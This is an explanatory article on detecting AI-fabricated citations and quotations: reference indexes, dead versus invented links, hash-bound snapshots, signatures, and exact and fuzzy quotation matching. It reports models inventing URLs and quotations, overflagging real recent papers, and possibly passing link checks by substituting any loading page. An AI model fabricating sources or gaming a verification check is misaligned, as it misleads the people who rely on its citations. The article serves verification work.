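Flagging a reference only when all three indexes lack it removes most of the false flags, but it also misses most of the bad references, because many of them have a real title but other details wrong. A good checker therefore has to flag both works that no index lists and works that an index lists with different details. Bibtex-updater does both, which is how it reaches 82.0% detection at about the same false positive rate as the strictest rule.

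If a work is missing from only one index, the sensible result is "unknown", and a person should check the reference. This can leave many references to check by hand. Bibtex-updater could not decide on 71% of the genuine biomedical references, partly because its rules expect full author names and a single publication year.

An index can also return an error instead of a result. Semantic Scholar rejected the researchers' access key for part of their testing, and OpenAlex began requiring a key in early 2026. A program that treats an error as "no record found" would flag every real paper it looked up during an outage.

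### Dead links and invented links

A dead link is weak evidence of fabrication because real web pages often disappear. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tried to distinguish pages that had disappeared from addresses that a model had invented. Its program requested each web address that a model had cited. If the page failed to load, the program looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A saved copy showed that the page had once existed. If there was none, the study counted the address as invented.

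Across ten models, 5 to 18% of the addresses failed to load, and the 3 to 13% mentioned earlier also had no saved copy. For OpenAI's deep-research agent, 10.1% of addresses failed to load but only 3.5% also had no saved copy, so treating every dead link as a fake would have been wrong about two times in three. For four other OpenAI models, none of the dead links had a saved copy, which suggests that those models had made them up.

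The archive is incomplete, so some of the addresses counted as invented were probably real pages that nobody had saved. The study presents its estimates as lower bounds, but these missing pages make them too high.

Live pages can also look dead to a program. Many academic publishers block automated visits and return a "forbidden" code. In a larger test, 17% of the addresses cited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned this code. When the researchers opened a sample of 383 such pages in a browser, 99.7% were live or behind a paywall or other block. The study did not count pages that returned this code as dead links, and any checker should do the same.

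Models can fix most dead links if they have a tool that tests links. With such a tool, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. But a model can pass this test by replacing a dead link with a link to any page that loads, so the new page still needs checking against the claim.

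### Papers newer than the model

A model that checks references from memory has trouble with papers published after its training data ends. GPT-5.1's training data ends in September 2024. In May 2026, Kim and colleagues gave it 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, and it wrongly flagged 75.9% of them. Eight of the twelve models they tested wrongly flagged more than half. Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged only 7.3%, about the same share as for older papers.

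Opus may have seen some of those papers in training, but it was apparently also willing to accept unfamiliar ones if nothing looked wrong. When the researchers gave it only the titles of 150 recent papers and asked for the authors, it could name them for just 29% of the papers, and it still accepted 84% of the rest.

Opus was much less willing to accept papers from 2026. It wrongly flagged 94.8% of biomedical papers from that year, and several other models flagged all of them. The models gave the date as the reason for 89% of the false flags, taking it to be in the future or beyond their training data. Telling the models today's date might prevent many of these mistakes.

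In a different prompt, Kim and colleagues reminded models that their knowledge has a cutoff and told them to answer "uncertain" when in doubt. GPT-5.1 then produced no false positives, but it answered "uncertain" for 94% of the recent references and 53% of the older ones. Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, answering "uncertain" for 49% of the recent references and 9% of the older ones, and its false positive rate fell from 18.6% to 9.7%.

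Looking the paper up is a better but incomplete solution. Semantic Scholar, Crossref and OpenAlex can take weeks or months to add a new preprint. arXiv's search immediately includes preprints posted there, so a checker should search the site where the paper appeared before relying on a general index.

A published error rate can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Between May and September 2026, Opus 4.7's false positive rate on the main HALLMARK set rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, and its detection rate from 75.2% to 90.6%. The researchers used the same model name, instructions and references both times, and they attribute the change to the hosted service behind the name. A journal that relies on a hosted model should keep a small set of known good and bad references and retest the model on it from time to time.

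### Invented works that databases list

The failures above mostly make a checker flag real works. A checker can also pass an invented work if that work gets into the index, like Tay's example with 43 citations in Google Scholar. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) traces another nonexistent paper, which 19 journal articles had cited in 2018 and 2019. Three of the 11 articles available in full listed it as a reference but never cited it in the text.

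Zhao and colleagues accept any title that several papers cite. This rule reduces false flags and makes sense for a cautious estimate of the total number of fabricated references, but it can let through fabricated works that have been cited repeatedly. To check a single reference, a program should look for a record from the publisher, a library or the archive that holds the work, because citations alone don't show that the work exists.

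Author records can also be wrong, so finding an author's name in a catalogue doesn't prove that the author is real. La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026) reports a preliminary study that found 1,655 records crediting academic works to people who apparently don't exist. The names in the article include Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, which also appear as the names of volcano experts, astronauts and characters in thrillers.

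Judges who punish people for citing fake cases have to name those cases in their opinions. A full-text search of a legal database may therefore find a fake case mentioned in a genuine opinion. A checker should search the database's list of decided cases instead.

Both big databases, Westlaw and Lexis, now put a warning at the top of these opinions. Westlaw describes the citations as unverified, probably generated by AI, and "not attributable to the Court." Lexis calls them unverifiable and possibly invalid. Both leave the fake citations in the text because they are part of the record, but try not to link them to anything. Lexis also plans to explain what is wrong with each one, such as a fictional name attached to a real number or a fictional quotation from a real case.

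According to UNC Law Library, 889 opinions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw had such a warning on 5 June 2026. Charlotin's database listed 1,058 US decisions at about that time, so some opinions that name fake cases probably have no warning or are not in the commercial databases. The warnings are written for human readers, so a program that reads only the body of the opinion would miss them.

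## Saving the source and tying the quotation to it with a hash

Even after finding the cited work, a program needs its text to check the quotation, and that text may have changed since the author read it. tianpan.co's *The Citation URL That Resolved*, a post on an engineer's blog, describes how such a change could hurt an honest company. The company's AI system answers a customer's question about regulations with an accurate quotation and a working link. Six months later, an auditor follows the link and finds that the page now says the opposite. The company can't prove that its system didn't invent the quotation, because the only evidence of the old wording is the system's own answer.

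The post cites a 2016 study that found that the content of roughly three in four web references in academic publications had changed. Some of those changes presumably didn't affect the cited passage, but an author can't know in advance which pages will change.

A *hash-bound quotation* is meant to solve this problem. The citing software stores the quotation with the hash of the saved copy, or *source snapshot*, and the position of the quoted words in that copy.

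### What the software records

Suppose an author quotes *Harlow*, the imaginary freight case, from a PDF on the court's website. The record might look like this, with invented hashes cut to their first eight characters:

| Field | Example | What a reader uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The opinion's page on the court's site | Fetching a separate copy |
| Time of retrieval | 4 December 2026, 14:02 UTC | Knowing which version the author saw |
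| Hash of the file as received | 9c41e0b7… | Confirming that a copy is the same file |
| Extraction tool and version | pdftotext 24.02 | Turning the file into plain text the same way |
| Hash of the extracted text | 52d8fa13… | Confirming that the text is the same |
| Start and end positions | 18,204 and 18,231 | Finding the passage |
| Quotation | "silence alone is not assent" | Comparing with the passage |

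The positions count characters from zero, and the second is the position just after the quotation ends. The difference, 27, is the quotation's length.

The extraction tool matters because a PDF mainly stores instructions for drawing letters on a page. One program may rejoin a word hyphenated at the end of a line, while another leaves the hyphen in or puts a footnote in the middle of a sentence. Two tools can therefore extract different texts, with different hashes, from the same file.

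### How a stranger checks it

A reader needs only this record and a copy of the file to check the quotation. The reader's program hashes the file, extracts the text with the tool named in the record, hashes the text, and reads characters 18,204 to 18,231. If both hashes match the record and those characters are the quoted words, the quotation is in the snapshot.

If the file's hash doesn't match, the reader has a different file from the one the author recorded. Somebody may have altered it, or it may be damaged or a later version. If the file matches but the extracted text doesn't, the reader probably used a different version or setting of the extraction tool, which is no reason to suspect the author.

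If both hashes match but the quoted words are not at the recorded position, the program should search the rest of the text. If it finds the words elsewhere, the software probably miscounted. The section sign "§", for example, is one character but takes up two bytes in UTF-8, the most common encoding, so a program that counts bytes will be off by one for every "§" before the quotation. If the words are nowhere in the text, either the quotation is invented or it differs from the source only in form, such as by using curly quotation marks, and normalisation would remove that difference.

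The reader can also fetch the page again from its address. tianpan.co recommends that companies do this regularly and sort the results into four groups: the page is identical, only its formatting or surrounding material differs, the passage has changed or disappeared, or the passage now has a different meaning. A program can sort most pages by comparing text, but a person has to judge whether the meaning has changed. If the passage has disappeared, either the site edited the page or the author's copy was never genuine, and the hash can't show which.

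### Hashing the file or the text

Everyone who downloads a court's PDF normally gets the same file, so readers can compare file hashes directly. Web pages are harder to compare because many servers build a new copy of the page for each visitor. A single different advertisement changes the hash even if the article is the same, so two people who save a news story a minute apart may get different hashes.

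Hashing only the extracted text avoids most of these mismatches, but extraction can discard important content, such as a retraction banner, and it removes any digital signature on the file. Recording hashes of both the file and the extracted text takes only 32 more bytes than recording one.

### Hashing each paragraph

Software can also hash a document paragraph by paragraph and combine the results in a *Merkle tree*. It hashes each paragraph, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value, the root, is left. For four paragraphs, with H for the hash and + for putting two values end to end:

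root = H( H( H(P1) + H(P2) ) + H( H(P3) + H(P4) ) )

To prove that P2 belongs to the document, the author supplies P2, the hash of P1, and the combined hash of P3 and P4. The reader hashes P2, combines the result with the supplied hashes to compute the root, and compares it with the recorded root, without seeing the other three paragraphs.

The proof needs one neighbouring hash, or sibling, for each level of the tree, which *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) gives as log<sub>2</sub> *n* siblings for *n* items. For a document of 1,024 paragraphs, that is ten siblings of 32 bytes each, or 320 bytes in all. Doubling the number of paragraphs adds only one sibling.

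*MerkleSpeech* (2026) applies the method to speech recordings. It divides a recording into chunks, hashes each chunk's fingerprint together with the chunk's number and an identifier for the recording, and signs the root of the hash tree. The identifier prevents anyone from presenting a chunk as part of a different recording. A system for court opinions could include the case number for the same purpose.

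A Merkle tree is unnecessary for a 20-page public court opinion because the author can supply the whole document. It is more useful when the author can't share the rest of the source. But a reader who sees only one paragraph can't tell whether the one before it begins "The appellant argues that", so a Merkle proof can make a distorted citation harder to spot.

The hidden paragraphs may not stay secret either. Anyone who suspects that a neighbouring paragraph is "The motion is denied." can hash that sentence and compare the result with the paragraph's hash. Adding a random number to each paragraph before hashing prevents this, provided the author keeps the numbers for the hidden paragraphs secret.

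### When the author made the copy

The author's computer records the time of retrieval, and the author can change it. A *trusted timestamp* gives better evidence. The author sends the snapshot's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time from its own clock and signs the two together. The service never receives the document. Software companies routinely use such timestamps when they sign programs. OpenTimestamps, a free alternative, combines many people's hashes in a Merkle tree and records the root in the Bitcoin blockchain.

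A timestamp shows that the snapshot existed by a certain time. The company with the angry auditor could use one to show that its copy was older than the dispute. A timestamp would help less against a planned forgery. If the court in *Mata* had required a timestamp from before the brief was filed, the lawyers could not have waited for a challenge before producing their "copies". But ChatGPT could have written the copies before the filing, and the timestamps would still have been valid.

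### Who keeps the copy

tianpan.co recommends keeping snapshots for as long as the answers that quote them, which may be seven years in a regulated industry. The post also argues that hashing the snapshot lets a company prove that it hasn't tampered with its own copy. That is true only if somebody else holds the hash or timestamps it.

The post advises storing only the smallest passage that contains the claim, to save space and avoid irrelevant text. This advice seems wrong for research and legal filings, where a reader needs the surrounding pages to judge whether the quotation is fair.

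An independent archive is usually a better place to keep the copy, because the author never handles it and readers have to trust only the archive. Perma.cc, which Harvard's law school library runs, visits a page at the author's request, saves what it receives and provides a permanent link. Many law journals and some courts use it for the web pages they cite. The Wayback Machine offers much the same service to the general public.

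Some sites block archives, and archives normally can't get past a paywall. Perma.cc lets users upload their own file when it can't capture a page, but then the copy comes from the author again.

### The forged judgment

None of the seven fields shows where the snapshot came from. Someone could ask a chatbot to write the whole *Harlow* opinion, save it as a PDF, enter the court's web address and run the citing software. Both hashes would match, and the quotation would appear at the location given in the record.

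A reader could catch this forgery by searching the court's site and finding no such case. This check works only for public documents that are still online. For anything else, the proof of origin has to come from somebody other than the author.

### Official signatures

The best proof is a signature from the source's publisher. The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) already signs documents on a large scale, and it requires PDFs in its online system to carry the digital signature of the Superintendent of Documents (GPO, 2020). According to its *Digital Content Solutions*, GPO also signs PDFs for other federal agencies, so a government report can have the same protection as a statute.

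GPO's site, GovInfo, includes federal court opinions, which the courts transfer securely to GPO for signing. The collection began as a pilot with three courts, and Gallagher Law Library (2014) reported that 87 courts, not quite half of the total, had joined by May 2014. Edwards (2026) writes in *United States Court Opinions GovInfo Search Strategies*, a memo to court clerks, that the collection covers appellate, district, bankruptcy and national courts. People and programs retrieved opinions from it 489 million times in the 2025 fiscal year, 75% more than the year before, according to FDLP's *Americans Have Accessed Government Information Through GPO More Than 15 Billion Times*. That figure doesn't measure how many readers check the signature, and probably very few do.

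If the court in *Mata* had demanded a signed PDF for each federal case, the lawyers could not have produced one for the fake *Varghese* opinion. But the same rule would have excluded many real cases, so a missing signature is not evidence of forgery. The collection goes back only to 2004 and is incomplete for its earlier years.

The signature also covers the PDF as a whole, so text copied from it is unsigned. The citing software therefore has to save the original file. GPO's seal appears on printed copies of a signed document, but anyone could paste the same picture onto a fake. GPO tells readers to check the signature by opening the file in Adobe's software, but many people read PDFs in a browser.

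State law is patchier. Under the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act, a model law from 2011, a state that makes an electronic legal text official must preserve it, keep it available to the public, and give readers a way to confirm that it is unaltered. The encyclopedia article *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* lists 24 states that have adopted the law, along with Washington, DC and the US Virgin Islands. It omits Oklahoma, whose version became law in May 2025 according to Plural Policy's *HB 2258* (2025), so at least 25 states have adopted it.

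That number overstates how much signed or hashed law there is. By 2025 only six of these jurisdictions had made their digital codes official: Ohio, Minnesota, Iowa, Hawaii, the District of Columbia and the Virgin Islands. UELMA often doesn't cover court decisions. The American Association of Law Libraries' list *UELMA Enactments*, which predates the 2025 adoptions, covers 22 states, and only seven of them clearly include court opinions. Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Twelve of the 22 expected no fiscal impact, though California budgeted at least $135,000 to set up its system and $40,000 a year to run it.

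States also use different methods. Propylon's *Safely Transitioning to Paperless Laws and Regulations* contrasts California, which signs PDFs as the federal government does, with Utah and Minnesota, which publish a hash for each document on a secure website. In the European Union, anyone can check a copy of an EU law by uploading it to the CheckLex site. Propylon, which sells publishing systems to legislatures, recommends published hashes because they work for any type of file and are cheaper to maintain. Published hashes would suit hash-bound quotation well, because a program could compare the file hash in the record with the one on the state's site. But unlike a signature, a published hash can't be used to check a document if the website is offline or has removed the old version.

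Journal articles rarely come with a signature that readers check, so a researcher who cites papers will depend on archives and fresh copies from the publisher much more than a lawyer who cites statutes does.

### Proof that a website served the page

If the publisher doesn't sign its pages, the author may still be able to prove to others that a particular website sent one, but a recording of an ordinary secure connection isn't enough. When a browser connects, the site proves its identity, and the two computers then agree on secret keys to protect the data. Because both computers have the same keys, the person using the browser could invent a page and encrypt it just as the site would.

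Systems such as TLSNotary add a third party, the notary. The reader's browser and the notary each hold part of the secret for the reader's side of the connection, so the reader can't forge a page alone. Once the reader has committed to the data received, the notary signs a statement about it. The reader can later reveal the article while keeping login details hidden. The website doesn't have to cooperate, which makes the method attractive for paywalled pages that an archive can't reach.

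Other people have to trust that the notary didn't collude with the reader, and the reader has to use the system while visiting the page. So far developers have used it mainly for cryptocurrency and online identity, and courts and journals don't ask for such proofs. The system also can't establish that the page is reliable. A notary would have confirmed that the unfinished paper someone uploaded on a conference deadline was on ResearchGate.

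### Hyphae and other attempts

*Hash-Chained Verbatim Quotation* (Gutiérrez, 2026), a preprint about a system named Hyphae, reports the most detailed test of hash-bound quotation so far. Hyphae stores passages of text and answers questions by printing the relevant ones word for word, joined by stock phrases such as "Drawing from working memory". It doesn't use a language model. Each record in its log includes the hash of the one before, so editing an old record breaks the chain at that point.

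Gutiérrez compared Hyphae with six language model systems and with a trivial program that only printed the retrieved passage. On 150 trivia questions, Hyphae and the trivial program both scored 100%. Language models that received the same passages scored between 70% and 96%, because they sometimes left the answer out when they reworded the passage. But Gutiérrez had chosen only passages that contained the answer, so any program that copied them out was certain to score 100%. On a second set of 34 questions, an automatic grader marked about 22% of Hyphae's factual statements as unsupported because of its stock phrases, compared with none for the trivial program.

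Gutiérrez reports all this prominently and concludes that the hashed log is the useful part. He tried editing, deleting, inserting and reordering records, and the log revealed every change. It missed changes only when the attacker also recalculated all the later hashes and replaced the final one. Signing the final hash with a key stored elsewhere fixed that. The trivial program did equally well when it had the same log. These results follow from how hashes work, so the test mainly shows that the code has no obvious bugs.

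A system that uses a language model could also offer this guarantee, although the preprint claims that none can because models paraphrase. Anthropic's citation feature and FullCite, described earlier, both produce exact quotations from supplied documents, and a developer could hash those documents too. The guarantee would cover only the quotations, as it does in Hyphae.

Hyphae doesn't solve the forgery problem either. Celiums AI acknowledges on the project's page, *Verifiable provenance for grounded retrieval*, that whether text entered the log faithfully is an open question. The preprint describes a partial remedy: whoever adds a passage signs a statement of where it came from. A forger could sign a false statement, but readers would know who was responsible for it.

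Several other developers focus on the log of what an AI system retrieved. *TrustChain-RAG* (2026) points out that an administrator can usually alter an ordinary log. Provenex, an open-source tool, issues receipts for the passages that reached the model. Its developer says anyone with the signing key can check a receipt, but if the same key also makes receipts, anyone who can check one could also forge one. A receipt also can't show that the model used the passage.

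The company Lemma offers a more ambitious version based on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Lemma's *Citation Proof* describes a way to prove, without revealing a document, that it has a certain hash and contains the quoted words at a certain position. In an example from *RAG Source Attestation*, also by Lemma, an AI system reviews a contract against an internal guideline that the firm later revises, and the proof shows which version the system cited.

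That could be useful inside a firm that keeps a trusted list of its own documents' hashes. However, Lemma gives no test results, and its claim that the proof rules out fabrication is wrong unless someone the reader trusts has confirmed the hash. Otherwise, a forged judgment would pass the check, and because the document stays hidden, the reader would be less likely to notice the forgery than with an ordinary PDF.

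### Copyright, paywalls and confidential records

Anyone can publish a hash without reproducing the source, because nobody can reconstruct an article from 32 bytes. But posting a full snapshot of a subscription article will often infringe copyright or break the subscription's terms, and even keeping a private collection of snapshots may do so, depending on the country. tianpan.co warns that a company that stores snapshots also takes on any associated licensing and privacy problems.

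US court opinions are the easiest sources to save, since nobody holds copyright in what the judges wrote. But Westlaw claims copyright in the summaries it adds, so the citing software should save the court's own version.

For a paywalled article, the author can publish the record and keep the snapshot private. A reader with a subscription can then download the article and compare hashes. Many publishers stamp each download with the date or the name of the library, which changes the file hash, so the extraction tool has to remove the stamp for the text hashes to match. Publishers could solve this problem by listing a hash of each article's text, which would not reveal any content.

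Confidential records need stronger methods because most readers will never be allowed to see the original. A Merkle proof can reveal one paragraph of a sealed transcript and hide the rest. Starling's *Document Redaction* describes a 2022 prototype, built with cryptographers at Stanford, for documents that a journalist has to censor. The documents were UN payroll files from an investigation of war crimes in Bosnia, and they contained personal details of uninvolved people. The software produces a zero-knowledge proof that the published PDF differs from the original only in the black boxes. Readers still have to trust someone who has seen the original to confirm that it is genuine. In a court case a judge could inspect it in private, but newspaper readers have to rely on the journalists or an outside expert.

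## Matching the quotation against the source text

Once a program has a copy of the source that the reader trusts, it can check a quotation by searching for the words. This is *substring verification*, and it takes only a few lines:

```
text     = normalise(extract_text(source_file))
quote    = normalise(quotation)
position = find(quote, text)
if position exists: return position
otherwise:          return "not found"
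```

The program first converts the file to plain text. It then normalises the quotation and the source text to remove differences in form, and searches the source for the quoted words in order and without gaps. Normalising deletes characters, so a position in the normalised text usually differs from the position in the original. The program has to track where each character came from to compare the result with a hash-bound record or show the reader the passage.

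This search would have flagged the false quotations in *Noland*, and every quotation needs it except those that software inserts. The search doesn't require a language model, and a model may do worse. Liu and colleagues planted misquotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms. Their GPT-5 agent found 95.2% of them, while weaker models caught only about half of the errors in quotations and descriptions of cases. A plain search would have caught every planted misquotation if it had the text of the opinion, because any replaced word breaks an exact match. Missing text was part of the difficulty, since 19.9% of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

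If the text does mark page breaks, the position also shows whether the quotation is on the cited page. GPT-5 caught only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) includes instructions for a model to reject a citation if the quoted words aren't on the cited page, even if the case is on the right topic. A program can apply the same rule more reliably.

### Removing differences of form

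Most programs normalise in roughly these ways:

| Step | In the source | After normalising |
|---|---|---|
| Store accented letters one way | "é" as an "e" followed by a separate accent | "é" as one character |
| Split ligatures | "final" with "fi" as a single character | "final" in five letters |
| Unify quotation marks and dashes | Curly marks, long dashes | Straight marks, hyphens |
| Rejoin words split at line ends | "as-" on one line, "sent" on the next | "assent" |
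| Collapse white space | Line breaks, tabs, double spaces | Single spaces |

Suppose the PDF of *Harlow*, the imaginary freight case, ends one line with "silence alone is not as-" and starts the next with "sent". Without the fourth step, the program would reject the genuine quotation "silence alone is not assent".

Normalising too much can make the search accept a misquotation. Removing all punctuation turns "give 2.5 mg twice daily" in a medical guideline into "give 25 mg twice daily", so a quotation with ten times the dose passes. Removing every hyphen makes "the director re-signed" identical to "the director resigned". Even NFKC, the standard Unicode option that splits ligatures, turns 10² into 102.

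A safer program tries the strictest comparison first, loosens it one step at a time, and reports how much loosening the match required. *GRACE* (Xu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for quotations from Canadian statutes. Its program looks for an exact match, then ignores white space and text formatting, then also ignores quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation. A reader can accept the exact matches and look quickly at the others.

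Normalisation matters more for some models than for others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models sections of medical guidelines in plain text and told them to copy the exact words behind each claim. Of Claude Opus 5's 1,065 quotations, 99.5% matched the source character for character, and the rest matched after normalising. Only 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched exactly, and another 23.9% matched after normalising.

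Quotations are harder to match against PDFs because text extraction can introduce errors. Imran and Solanky (2026), in *ResearchQA*, tested eight models on questions about scientific papers and found that their extraction tool put spaces in the middle of words. As a last resort, their program removes all spaces from the quotation and the source. This allows genuine quotations to match, but it would also match "the money is now here" with "the money is nowhere".

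Even so, between 15% and 30% of each model's quotations failed. Imran and Solanky treat these failures as a measure of fabrication, but many of them probably have another cause. On the plain text of the medical guidelines, Haiku 4.5 scored 69.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 97.4%, but on the PDFs they scored about the same, at 84.5% and 83.4%. The text extraction, rather than the model, seems most likely to have limited the PDF scores. Models that can read PDFs received the original file, while the matching program searched the extracted text. A model could therefore copy a sentence correctly and still fail because the extraction had garbled it.

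### What a failed match means

The best evidence on why matches fail comes from *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for checking AI answers to veterinary questions. Six models received 67 questions, with up to ten research articles for each question, and were asked to support every claim with excerpts from the articles. They produced about 12,650 excerpts. A program searched the articles for each excerpt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted the ones the program could not match into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and inventions.

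| Model | Exact match | Genuine, allowing for ellipses and formatting | Faithful paraphrase | Invented | Share of failed exact matches that are inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 98.3% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 96.6% | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 84.4% | 93.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 96.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 91.0% | 7.1% | 1.9% | 7% |
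| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 62.1% | 23.4% | 14.5% | 25% |

The last three columns come from subtracting the published percentages. GPT-5.4 scores much lower than Gemini on exact matches mainly because it often shortens quotations with ellipses. When Kartáč and colleagues used fuzzy matching, which allows for ellipses, its score rose from 80% to 93%.

A journal that treated every failed exact match as a fabrication would be wrong about 97% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75% for Mistral Small 4. The lowest fabrication figures are uncertain, because Gemini's sorting agreed with hand labels in only 89% of a sample of 100, and Gemini was also sorting its own excerpts. But even if the true number of fabrications were several times higher, most failed matches for the better models would still have other causes.

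If a quotation fails to match only because of formatting, the checking program is at fault. When a writer puts quotation marks around a faithful paraphrase, a lawyer should correct the writer's mistake before filing because the source doesn't contain those words, but it doesn't deserve the same response as an invented holding. A good program would therefore report "not found", show the closest passage it could find, and let a person decide whether the quotation was fabricated.

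A search can also fail because the program looked in the wrong place. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a database of facts about plants and animals, with supporting quotations for about 5.4 million entries. An exact search verified 90.1% of the quotations. More than a third of the failures came from one type of entry, whose source text the project had not stored in the column that the program searched. A quotation from a court opinion's footnotes could easily fail in the same way if the extraction tool dropped them.

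### Fuzzy matching

Most people use "fuzzy matching" to mean something broader than VetScore's allowance for ellipses: the program accepts a passage if it is similar enough to the quotation. A common measure is

similarity = 2*M* / *T*

where *M* is the number of matching words and *T* is the total number of words in both texts. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0.

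Suppose *Harlow* says "A carrier that stays silent has not agreed to new terms", which is 11 words, and a brief quotes it without the "not". All ten words of the quotation match, so the similarity is 2 × 10 / 21, or 0.95. Here is how that compares with two less serious differences:

| Quotation | *M* | *T* | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops "not" from the 11-word sentence | 10 | 21 | 0.95 |
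| Is accurate, but a scanner misread two words of the source sentence | 9 | 22 | 0.82 |
| Replaces two words out of ten with synonyms, as in Liu and colleagues' "carve-outs" example | 8 | 20 | 0.80 |

The quotation that reverses the source's meaning scores highest, so any pass mark that accepts the accurate quotation also accepts the reversed one. This happens because the formula gives "not" the same weight as any other word.

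OpenNovelty uses this measure as part of a longer calculation. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OPENNOVELTY*, built the system to look for earlier work that undermines a paper's claim to be new, and they ran it on more than 500 submissions to a machine learning conference. When the system finds such work, a language model has to quote both papers as evidence. A program converts the quotations to lower case, strips punctuation from the ends of words, and looks in the papers for pieces of each quotation at least 20 characters long. It counts a piece as found if at least 60% of its words match, then calculates

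confidence = 0.7 × (average share of words matched in the pieces found) + 0.3 × (share of pieces found)

and accepts the quotation if the result is above 0.6. If there are more than 300 words between one piece and the next, it halves the result. Since half of the maximum is 0.5, such a quotation can never pass.

The quotation without "not" passes easily. Even if the program counted only the longest unbroken run, "A carrier that stays silent has", it would match six words out of ten, and the confidence would be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.72. OpenNovelty does sensibly withdraw the finding against the paper if it can't verify the quotations, so a false alarm from the matcher doesn't hurt the author.

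Other formulas share the weakness. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) accepts a passage if the number of words to add, remove or replace is at most 15% of the quotation's length, and never more than ten. A ten-word quotation can therefore lose one word, and a 70-word quotation can have ten wrong.

Some programs compare meaning instead of words. They convert each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Imran and Solanky rejected this method for quotations because it would accept any invented sentence on the paper's topic.

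Fuzzy matching is still a good way to find a passage. When a program can't find an exact match, it can use fuzzy matching to locate the nearest one, then show the two versions side by side with the differences highlighted so that readers can easily spot a change such as a missing "not".

### Brackets, ellipses and omitted citations

Lawyers often change quotations, which their conventions allow if they mark the change. An exact-match search would reject many of these quotations, so a legal checker needs rules for each convention.

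Brackets mark letters or words that the writer changed. "[T]he" changes only the capitalization, which the program can ignore. "Agree[d]" changes the end of a word, so the program should accept any ending there. Whole words in brackets, as in "[The carrier] must bear the loss", normally explain a pronoun, so the program has to accept whatever the source has there. This is more dangerous, because if the source has "The shipper must bear the loss", the quotation passes even though it names the wrong company. The program should show the reader what the brackets replaced.

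Opinions cite many other cases, often in the middle of a sentence. A lawyer who leaves a citation out of a quotation usually writes "(citation omitted)" at the end, without marking where the citation was. The program therefore has to remove citations from the source before it searches for the quotation, and the Free Law Project's lookup service can already identify them. Online opinions also often include the printed volume's page numbers in the text, as in "silence alone \*648 is not assent". The program should remove these for the search but keep them for checking the page.

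Ellipses cause the most trouble. The usual method is to split the quotation at each ellipsis and search for the fragments separately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ignore fragments shorter than ten characters and require at least two others to appear in their original order. A quotation that reverses the source's meaning can still pass. If the source says "The court did not hold that silence amounts to assent", a brief could quote it as "The court did ... hold that silence amounts to assent", and both fragments would be long enough and in the right order. The shorter "The court did ... hold" would fail, but only because "hold" is too short to count, which leaves one fragment.

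Rejecting every quotation that omits words isn't practical either, especially for statutes. A section may begin "A carrier must" and then list a dozen duties, ending with "keep records for six years". A lawyer who needs only that duty will quote the opening words and the last item. Xu and colleagues found that the model writing answers for their dataset often did this, and that a plain search would have flagged these valid quotations as fabricated. They accept a quotation in pieces if every piece occurs in the act.

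Their results suggest that this leniency lets few accidental inventions through. They trained a small model on their dataset and had it answer questions about statutes. When the model had the statute, 68.9% of its quotations matched word for word, and the looser rules raised that to 80.2%. When it had to quote from memory, it invented most of its quotations, and the looser rules raised the share only from 15.8% to 16.8%. The looser rules don't protect against someone who takes a real sentence and removes the word "not".

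### Three rules and what they cost

A minimum fragment length prevents coincidental matches. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in Cormac McCarthy's novels, checks quotations from the King James Bible by searching for four-word fragments. "It came to pass" occurs hundreds of times in that translation, so a four-word match proves little. But a long minimum excludes many important legal quotations. "Silence alone is not assent" has only five words, and "cruel and unusual" is shorter than OpenNovelty's 20-character minimum. For short phrases, the program could search only the cited page and require an exact match.

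Limiting the gap between quoted fragments stops a writer from building a sentence out of distant parts of the source. OpenNovelty's limit of 300 words is far too high for a court opinion, where that distance can separate one party's argument from the judge's answer. Requiring all the fragments to come from one paragraph would be better. That rule would wrongly flag some quotations from long statutory lists, so statutes need a separate rule that allows fragments from any item in the same section. None of these limits catches a deleted "not", which leaves a gap of only one word.

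A person can catch a misleading omission if they see the omitted words. The program prints the full source passage with the omitted part highlighted, and the reader decides whether the omission matters. How much time this takes depends on how often the writer omits words. About 12% of GPT-5.4's excerpts in the VetScore test, or about six per answer, needed the allowance for ellipses. None of Opus 5's or Gemini 3.8 Flash's quotations in the medical guideline test needed it. A program could save time by first listing omissions that contain words such as "not", "unless" or "except", but it shouldn't hide the rest, because "The court reluctantly declined to hold" is negative and contains none of those words.

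None of these rules helps when a writer quotes a complete sentence exactly but out of context.

### Scans and transcripts

A scanned document is a picture, so a program has to recognise the letters before it can search for a quotation. Small error rates add up over the length of a quotation. If the software reads 99% of characters correctly and its errors are independent, it has a 76% chance of reading all 27 characters of "silence alone is not assent" correctly. For 128 characters, the average length of an excerpt in the VetScore test, the chance is only 28%. At 99.9% accuracy, the chances rise to 97% and 88%.

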